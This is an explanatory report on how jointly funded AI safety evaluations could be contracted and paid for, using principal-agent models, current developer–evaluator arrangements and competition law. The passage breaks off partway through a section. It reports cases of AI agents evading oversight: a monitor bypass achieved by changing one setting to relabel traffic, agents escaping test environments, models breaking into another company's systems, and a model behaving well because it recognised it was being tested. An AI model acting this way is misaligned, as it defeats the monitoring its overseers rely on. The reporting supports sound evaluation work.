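# Shared incentive contracts for jointly funded AI safety evaluation

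## What does a shared evaluation contract have to solve?

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, run these tests themselves and also bring in outside organisations, called evaluators. In a shared evaluation contract, several developers pay for one evaluation together, or divide the testing among themselves and agree on what each will earn for doing it. No published economic model seems to cover exactly this arrangement. The relevant theory comes from contract economics, which developed around contracts with employees, suppliers and insurance customers, and it applies only to the extent that its assumptions also hold for shared evaluations.

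### What an evaluation produces, and why share one

A developer that pays for an outside evaluation mostly gets a report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments are used to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and fill gaps in expertise. Most outside evaluators so far have tested models remotely, through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper kind of assessment. In March 2026 a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled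 an agent's activity and hid it from them.

Some of the cost of safety evaluation depends little on whose model is tested. This includes writing test tasks, building the software that runs them, and finding people who know enough about biology or computer intrusion. Three developers who separately commission the same test suite pay these costs three times. They also draw on the same few specialists. Time, compute, access and expertise are all scarce, according to a paper by the French evaluation institute INESIA that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises.

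The threats overlap too. Charnock and colleagues cite incidents from both Anthropic and OpenAI in which weak monitoring or containment let agents evade oversight, escape their test environments or reach outside systems. A weakness found at one company is a reason to look for it at others. The newsletter article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that separate evaluations are hard to compare, because developers view risks differently and have no standard measures of them. Nine national governments and the European Union have their own reasons to want common measures. Their joint network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, argues for "shared ways to understand these systems" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

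Developers can share test designs and expertise fairly easily, but much of the investigation is specific to one company and can't be pooled. METR judged that some of the flaws it found at Anthropic would have been far from obvious to anyone without detailed knowledge of that company's infrastructure.

### Two arrangements

In contract economics, the principal is the party that offers a contract, and the agent is the party whose effort the contract is meant to induce. An agent in this sense is a person or organisation, not a piece of software. Developers can be either principals or agents.

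In the *hired-evaluator* arrangement, the developers are principals who hire one evaluator to test all their systems or a problem they share. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which frontier companies pool money in a common assessment fund.

In the *split-testing* arrangement, the developers are agents. One tests for help with cyberattacks, another for deception, and a third for biological risks, and each earns a reward from a common fund or from an outside payer such as a government. The closest formal work studies software rather than companies. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) has an outside payer reward two self-interested programs in a simple coin-collecting game, aiming to raise their joint welfare while paying as little as possible. Payments that the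 payer had learned to target did significantly better than a cruder hand-written scheme with the same total subsidy. This gives some reason to think that the form of the reward matters as well as the size of the fund, though the result may not carry over to companies.

When developers jointly hire an evaluator, each may hope that the others will pay for its diligence. When they divide the testing among themselves, a developer may do its share badly and still benefit from everyone else's results. The underlying difficulty in both arrangements is that someone's effort can't be observed.

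### Hidden effort and risk

A payer can count the weeks an evaluator spends on a job but cannot easily see whether they went into the attacks most likely to succeed or into routine checks that fill a report. Economists call this problem moral hazard. Because the payer cannot observe effort, pay has to depend on results, which reflect effort only imperfectly. AI testing makes results a still less reliable sign of effort, because the same input can produce different outputs by chance and the access a developer grants shapes the whole method, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains.

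Pay that depends on noisy results is risky pay, and most people and organisations dislike risk. The standard way to put a number on the dislike is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a party values as highly as the risky payment. The usual simplification is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which a party's attitude to a given gamble does not change with its wealth. Its utility from an amount of money w is −exp(−r·w), where r measures risk aversion. If the payment follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the certainty equivalent comes out as

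certainty equivalent = mean − (r/2) × variance.

A party with r = 1 values a payment with mean 10 and variance 4 the same as a certain 8, while a risk-neutral party, with r = 0, values it at the full 10. The difference of 2 is the risk premium. The CARA assumption is more convenient than realistic, since an evaluator with six months' money in the bank probably fears a bad quarter more than it would after a large grant. The assumption lets us treat certainty equivalents like cash, adding them across parties and shifting them between parties with fixed payments.

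The last condition is the participation constraint, which means that the evaluator signs only if the contract is worth at least as much to it as its best alternative. Holmström (2016) concludes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that the principal ends up bearing the agent's extra effort and risk, because the agent has to be compensated for both. Developers who shift risk onto an evaluator will therefore have to pay it more.

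### The one-payer benchmark

Suppose first that there is a single risk-neutral payer. The evaluator chooses effort e, which nobody else sees. The measured result is x = e + noise, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the evaluator c·e²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Pay is linear in the result and equals f + βx, where f is a fixed sum and β is the pay slope, the amount pay rises when the measured result improves by one unit. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the payer.

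The evaluator's expected pay is f + β·e and the variance of its pay is β²σ². Its certainty equivalent is therefore

f + β·e − c·e²/2 − r·β²σ²/2.

Only the second and third terms depend on effort. The evaluator increases effort until the last unit of effort costs as much as it earns, c·e = β, which gives e = β/c. Raising the fixed fee does not change effort.

The payer expects (1 − β)·e − f. Adding the two parties' positions together cancels the pay itself, which only moves money between them, and leaves the joint surplus:

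e − c·e²/2 − r·β²σ²/2.

Both sides should want the slope that makes this as large as possible, because from any other slope they could move to it and adjust f so that each gains. Putting in e = β/c turns the surplus into β/c − β²/(2c) − r·β²σ²/2. Its derivative with respect to β is zero when 1/c − β/c − r·β·σ² = 0, and so

β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²), with effort β/c.

The fixed sum f then takes whatever value just satisfies the participation constraint. Holmström gives the same formula, and *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) derives it in much the same steps. In *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025), a general search algorithm that started from random contracts also settled on the formula's values, across risk aversions from 0.001 to 100.

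A running example uses three invented developers, A, B and C, with risk aversion 1, 2 and 4. They would give up 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively to avoid a gamble with variance 1. They share an evaluator with r = 1, and c and σ² are both 1. A unit of the evaluator's effort is worth 1 to the group, summed across its members. If the group acts as one risk-neutral payer, the best slope is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

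| Pay slope β | Effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the developers could see effort, they would order one unit of it for a flat fee, and the surplus would be 0.5. When effort is hidden, even the best contract yields only half that surplus. Passing the full value of the work on to the evaluator (β = 1) yields no more surplus than paying nothing for results, because the risk premium cancels the whole gain. A noisier measure weakens the best contract's incentive, and with σ² = 4 the slope β falls to 0.2.

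A, B and C count as risk-neutral when the question is how strongly to reward the evaluator, whether through one contract or several. Their own risk aversion starts to matter when they have to divide an uncertain bill or benefit among themselves, and in split testing, where their own pay depends on results.

In the example, the evaluator's outside option is worth zero, so the fixed sum is zero and pay is half the measured result. Noise makes that result negative about 31 percent of the time, and the evaluator would then owe the developers money. Ivanov and colleagues follow the common practice of ruling out such payments. An evaluator whose outside option is worth 2 would receive a fixed sum of 2 and almost never face this problem, but a small organisation on a low retainer would.

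### Why a straight line?

The formula finds the best *linear* contract, but James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that the best contract isn't linear if the agent acts only once. The payer can then come as close as it likes to the full surplus by paying a flat wage and threatening a severe penalty for a very bad result. Gibbons calls the linear solution "tidy but flawed" for this reason.

*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) proves that when an agent has CARA preferences and acts repeatedly while watching results accumulate, the optimal pay is a linear function of counts, one for each kind of event the parties can observe. An evaluator would then earn a set price for each severe flaw and another for each minor one. Pay is linear because an agent who can watch the score can exploit any kink in the scheme. If a contract promises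 a bonus at the tenth confirmed vulnerability, an evaluator that reaches ten in the second week has no reason to look for an eleventh, or may save it for the next contract.

A three-week search for flaws fits this picture reasonably well. It fits the continuous-time version of the result less well, because that version assumes frequent, small shocks, but the most important finding in a safety evaluation may come once or never.

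Gabriel Carroll's 2015 work offers a different defence of linear pay, for principals who do not know everything the agent could do. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a UK AISI research agenda, notes that his result assumes no available action could severely harm the principal. UK AISI has misbehaving AI systems in mind, but the assumption is doubtful for evaluators too. An evaluator with an employee's access to a developer's systems can leak secrets worth far more than the fee. A linear bonus does nothing to prevent that, so the contract also needs security terms.

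Risk aversion is also open to doubt. Gibbons suspects that it matters less between firms than for individuals. That seems right for large developers but less so for evaluators, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as relying on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. The argument for muted incentives doesn't need risk aversion, though, because it can rest on what an evaluator's "result" might be.

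### What can count as a result?

The x in the formula has to be something that both sides can observe and, in a dispute, prove. Confirmed vulnerabilities are the obvious candidate, since a developer can reproduce a flaw within days of hearing about it. But an evaluator can raise the count by finding important flaws or by padding the report with trivial ones. Gibbons gives a formula for the case where the agent is risk-neutral and the only problem is that the measure rewards the wrong things. If real searching and padding raise the count equally and take the same effort, but only searching has value, his formula gives a slope of 0.5. This is the same slope as in the running example, with the same surplus of 0.25, even though this case involves no noise or risk aversion.

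Later incidents are closer to what developers care about, but they are slow to emerge and ideally rare, and they depend on what the developer did after reading the report. In an insurance example from Holmström, precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The customer should then pay a fixed deductible and the insurer the rest, because the size of the loss carries no further information about the precautions. By the same logic, a missed flaw that leads to an incident might justify docking an evaluator's pay, but there is no reason to scale the deduction with damage that its testing could not have influenced. Establishing what happened is also hard. Charnock and colleagues recount that when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the investigators spent six days on site and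 could not query the model involved.

A third possibility is replication, in which a second team repeats the work and the first team's pay depends on whether its findings hold up. This costs a good part of what another evaluation would. It also requires the first team to have written down what it tested, against which risk and in what context, which is roughly what the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends anyway. Two teams using the same methods may miss the same things.

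The hardest case is when an evaluator finds nothing. The system may be sound, but the evaluator may also have been lazy, lacked access, or used a test that could not have caught the problem. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to flag severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which explicit remarks about being under evaluation rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one phase of training.

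Part of this fits into the benchmark. If the number of flaws in a system is unknown and adds a variance of 3 to the existing noise of 1, then σ² becomes 4 and the slope drops from 0.5 to 0.2. But the benchmark also assumes that each extra unit of effort raises the expected result by one. In a system with no flaws, extra effort finds nothing, so the count is the same whether the evaluator works hard or not at all. Pay per flaw therefore gives the evaluator least for examining the safest system, where an honest all-clear may be very valuable, while pay for an all-clear would reward not looking. A partial remedy is to make "we could not tell" a separate permitted result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends this so that a developer cannot secure a pass by withholding information, and it would also stop an evaluator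 from presenting thin work as reassurance.

Part of the evaluator's job also can't be counted, such as judging whether today's alignment techniques will still work on next year's models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot, and whose work is worthless without care. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and will divide it as the customer asks. Any reward for punctuality then draws all of the builder's attention away from care, so the best linear contract is a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. Few evaluations are this extreme. Some of the judgement leaves evidence that a competent reader can assess, and time spent hunting for flaws often improves the judgement. When flaw-hunting and judgement compete for the evaluator's time,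 though, the right slope for A, B and C is below 0.5 and may be close to zero.

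## How do AI developers pay for outside testing today?

No AI developer has disclosed tying an evaluation organisation's pay to what it finds. The clearest commitment is in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025): "No payment is ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment." In the benchmark's notation, β is zero. Some evaluators take no money from developers at all.

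Outsiders can't fully check this. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside its commitment make the terms confidential. If other developers use similar clauses, an evaluator could be earning a bonus without outsiders knowing.

AI developers do pay some individuals by result. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around a model's safeguards. A bounty resembles the set price per flaw in Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 theorem. But bounty hunters can quit whenever the search stops paying, and nobody relies on them to say that a system is safe.

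METR found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic even though it takes no fees from AI companies, which contradicts the benchmark's prediction that an evaluator on a flat fee makes no effort. Evaluators presumably also care about the work itself, their reputation and whether a developer will invite them back. They are therefore more like the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper, who does some work without a bonus and might do worse work with one.

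Even when each contract pays a flat fee, an auditor's pay over several contracts depends on its results if developers stop hiring their critics. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up.

### Fees, credits and free access

Usually, one developer invites one evaluator to examine one model. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in the form of a fee, free use of its models, or both, and some decline it. The work varies. Before the release of GPT-5, outside teams ran their own tests of deception, computer intrusion and the planning of laboratory work. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI ran the main experiment itself, retraining the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outsiders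 to criticise the method, because few organisations apart from the big developers could have run the experiment.

OpenAI also controls publication. Under the published excerpts, an evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Anything the evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says its review checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

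Developers keep this control even when the tester refuses the fee. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the test. METR needed access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards and to the raw text of the model's reasoning, among other things. Only OpenAI could supply that access, and it could attach conditions.

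METR gets most of its money from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free access to their models, which it uses for research and evaluations.

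METR has tightened its rule on donations from AI developers' employees. In an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to such donations if none came from senior decision-makers and they made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs.

METR has raised substantial funding despite this policy. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At least for the best-known evaluator, a shortage of skilled people may therefore be a bigger constraint than a shortage of money. A shared contract that only adds money could increase competition for the same specialists.

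The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) similarly refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts model credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models without payment, using a sealed computing environment that kept the test questions from Google and the model's internals from AVERI. Google received a confidential report, and the public got a description of the method but no safety score.

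That pilot's technical report put the extra computing at under 5 percent and identified legal agreements, code review and coordination between people as the main expense. A standing shared contract could spread some of these costs over many tests.

Governments also pay for some testing, but developers can decline it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, a first for a major model.

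From January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Brundage has suggested a different rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, and has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Besides testing finished models, the evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day.

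Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has waived its right to block what METR publishes, and can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

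Only METR has these terms. Evaluators one tier down get less information but can also publish without approval. In the bottom tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Gyges doubts that even the top tier matters much, since Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own funds for the first trials of embedded evaluation, but Anthropic pays directly for staff from Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

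OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.
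- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by rewarded trial and error. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

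OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and five other companies signed the accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside assessment, in September.

These terms fall well short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff the team speaks to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist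 yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo can publish more freely than OpenAI's older contracts allowed, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal weakens its case. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it agreed not to do so merely because the data look bad.

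Employees' willingness to talk to outside evaluators matters as much as their permission to do so. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators will find less if the employees who know where to look are afraid to tell them.

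The benchmark can represent restricted access as a higher cost of effort, c. Suppose the restrictions double c from 1 to 2 for the evaluator that A, B and C share. The best slope then falls from one half to one third, effort falls from one half to one sixth, and the joint surplus falls from 0.25 to about 0.083. Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, developers who want more from an evaluator may do better to open their systems than to design a cleverer bonus.

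Coverage of the four OpenAI agreements does not mention fees. OpenAI's 2025 policy implies that it would offer to pay all four organisations, but METR's policy implies that METR would refuse. Whether or not it is paid, METR now has to divide a small staff between two rival developers that have given it quite different terms.

### The AI Safety Fund

The closest existing example of a shared fund is the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023 and has had more than $10 million in funding. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists as funders four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), three philanthropic organisations (Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation) and one individual donor, Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not list each funder's share, so the fund offers no public precedent for how rivals might split costs.

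The fund has made two rounds of grants, the first of which began in April 2024. The second, which the Forum announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients out of over 100 proposals, an average of a little under half a million dollars each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the funded projects. Apollo received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) without looking at the model's internals. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and Faculty is automating the search for biosecurity weaknesses.

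These are mostly tools and test methods that any developer could use. A grant for a new benchmark doesn't require anyone to open confidential systems or decide whose model gets tested first. The fund therefore pays for the evaluation work that is easiest to share, while the bilateral agreements cover company-specific investigation.

The pooled fund also leaves some evaluators with direct ties to individual developers. Apollo, Faculty and SecureBio all have grants from the fund. Apollo also has an agreement with OpenAI, Faculty has a paid engagement at Anthropic, and SecureBio works in Anthropic's lowest access tier. Because there are so few specialists, the fund and developers are likely to use the same organisations.

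The Meridian Institute originally ran the fund. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined research into urgent problems. Four companies have shown that they can pay into one fund, but the Forum, which now manages the money, belongs to the industry that supplied much of it.

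### Rivals testing each other

Developers can also exchange testing with a competitor, each examining the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, they aimed to expose blind spots in each company's internal tests and to show that leading developers could cooperate on safety. Each company published its findings, and the accounts of the exercise mention no payment.

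Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following instructions in the right order of authority and at refusing to reveal hidden prompts. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. The OpenAI models answered more questions but made up more of the answers, while the Claude models often declined to answer. OpenAI said the point of the tests was to understand general tendencies, not to rank the models.

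That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools. The terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic promised to keep some access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation but did not explain how this would work, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026). Any contract for cross-testing has to distinguish between studying a rival's model and learning how to compete with it.

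Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release. Soon afterward, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a more modest plan for a legally binding agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would test each other's commercial models through an API without keeping each other's data. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original report, the companies and their lawyers had discussed the agreement earlier in the year, and it excluded unreleased models. It therefore lacks the main advantage of Musk's proposal, which is the chance to find flaws before they reach users.

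It's not clear what became of the deal. The Information's original article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, has a past-tense headline. Ehsan (2026) claims in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, published on an investment site, that the companies quietly dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. Fladgate's digest still described negotiations in late October, and nobody has reported a signed agreement.

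Payment in kind has the same weakness as a flat fee, because a developer gets access to its rival's models whether it searches hard or not. It has a competitive reason to look for embarrassing flaws, but it knows the rival can retaliate, and the two companies could easily settle into testing each other gently. A promise to keep no data would protect trade secrets but, depending on its wording, could also require deleting the records a second team would need to check the first team's work.

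### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a larger proposal, calling for a common organisation to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* explains that independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, and that start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

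Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government oversight and is funded by those firms. He wrote that funding for the AI version "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

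The current version of the plan has no role for the government. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

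The authority described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan adds that the companies have not set out its enforcement powers and that her outlet had not independently verified the report. A news aggregator has since listed the authority as launched, but no announcement from the three companies seems to support this, so as of December 2026 it is safer to treat it as a plan.

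No funding formula has emerged. Equal shares would be hardest on the smallest member. Shares proportional to revenue would make the largest member pay the most, and it would probably expect the most influence in return. Charging per model tested would match costs most closely, but it would also give developers a reason to submit fewer models. The formula also depends on what the testing body does, which the companies may not have decided. A body that only certifies auditors would need much less money than one that runs large-scale tests.

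The table compares the main arrangements. Where it says "not reported", the terms may exist in a private contract.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What pay depends on | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before release | OpenAI, unless the evaluator declines | OpenAI | The work, never the findings | OpenAI approves |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic | No fee | METR, apart from narrow removals |
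| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported, but OpenAI's policy excludes findings | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | The fund, by competition | Winning a grant | Not reported |
| 2025 cross-testing | Each developer, in kind | The two developers | No reported payment | Each developer published its findings |
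| Standards Authority (planned) | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Any contract between A, B and C is an agreement between competitors, so competition law applies. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals without examining their effects in detail, especially agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They would normally apply this rule to an agreement to share the cost of safety tests.

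The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research but does not grant immunity. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, including ventures for experiments, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages.

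The Act does not extend this protection to members who exchange information about costs, prices or marketing, unless the venture reasonably requires it. It also does not protect agreements that restrict members' other research, except to protect proprietary information. The statute therefore suits a promise to test models together fairly well, but not a promise to slow down work on the next model.

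A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organisations that write standards and check compliance with them. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a Standards Authority by themselves, it might not be open or balanced enough to qualify, and even if it did, the protection would not cover the three companies. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

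The public dispute has mostly been about pace. Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Fladgate describes the waiver as a way to coordinate on safety standards, while Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes it as a way to coordinate on pace. This difference matters because companies can already do a good deal together on standards, whereas an agreement on pace comes close to an agreement to limit output.

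Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. He may think none is needed, as some have inferred, but a company can also accept the legal risk or slow down without an agreement with its rivals. Slowing down alone doesn't break Section 1, which applies only to agreements.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", or shutting out future competitors. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's about not waiting. The allegation doesn't establish that there was an agreement.

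A safety motive would not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who agreed to release models more slowly for safety would face a similar objection, so Amodei seems right that coordinating on pace needs a change in the law, or at least explicit permission.

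A shared evaluation contract probably doesn't need a waiver if it sticks to testing. A, B and C can agree on test methods, split the evaluator's bill and receive reports about their own systems. They should be more careful about sharing planned release dates or the abilities of unreleased models, which the evaluator can often keep confidential. The riskiest clause would bar members from releasing a model until it passes the joint test. Each developer could adopt that policy alone, and a government could require it of all three, but an agreement among them might look like a restriction on output.

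The evaluator's fee also needs care, because competition law protects sellers from buyers who collude. If A, B and C hire one evaluator through a genuine joint project, negotiating one fee is part of the project. But agreeing beforehand on the most that any of them will pay is price fixing if they hire evaluators separately.

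## What happens if each developer contracts separately?

Evaluators such as METR already work for rival developers under separate agreements, and nobody has reported that the developers coordinated them. Economists call it common agency when several principals separately offer contracts to the same agent. If A, B and C did this and each paid partly by result, the evaluator would respond to the sum of the three contracts, which nobody had designed as a whole. In the running example, the group would lose a quarter of its surplus as a result.

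The standard theory is Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986). It covers agents shared by choice, such as a broker who sells for several manufacturers, and agents who have no say, such as a firm taxed by both state and federal governments. A shared evaluator resembles the broker, though the model leaves out the hiring stage and has the agent accept all the offers or none. Bernheim and Whinston also point out that when firms in one industry share an agent, the law may forbid them to cooperate openly. Competition law, as well as mistrust, can therefore lead developers to contract separately.

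### How separate offers settle

In the model, risk-neutral principals simultaneously offer payments that depend on a result they can all see. After seeing the offers, the agent decides whether to take part and then chooses an action that the principals cannot see. The offers are in equilibrium if no principal could do better by changing its own offer, given how the agent would respond, and no principal would prefer that the work not happen.

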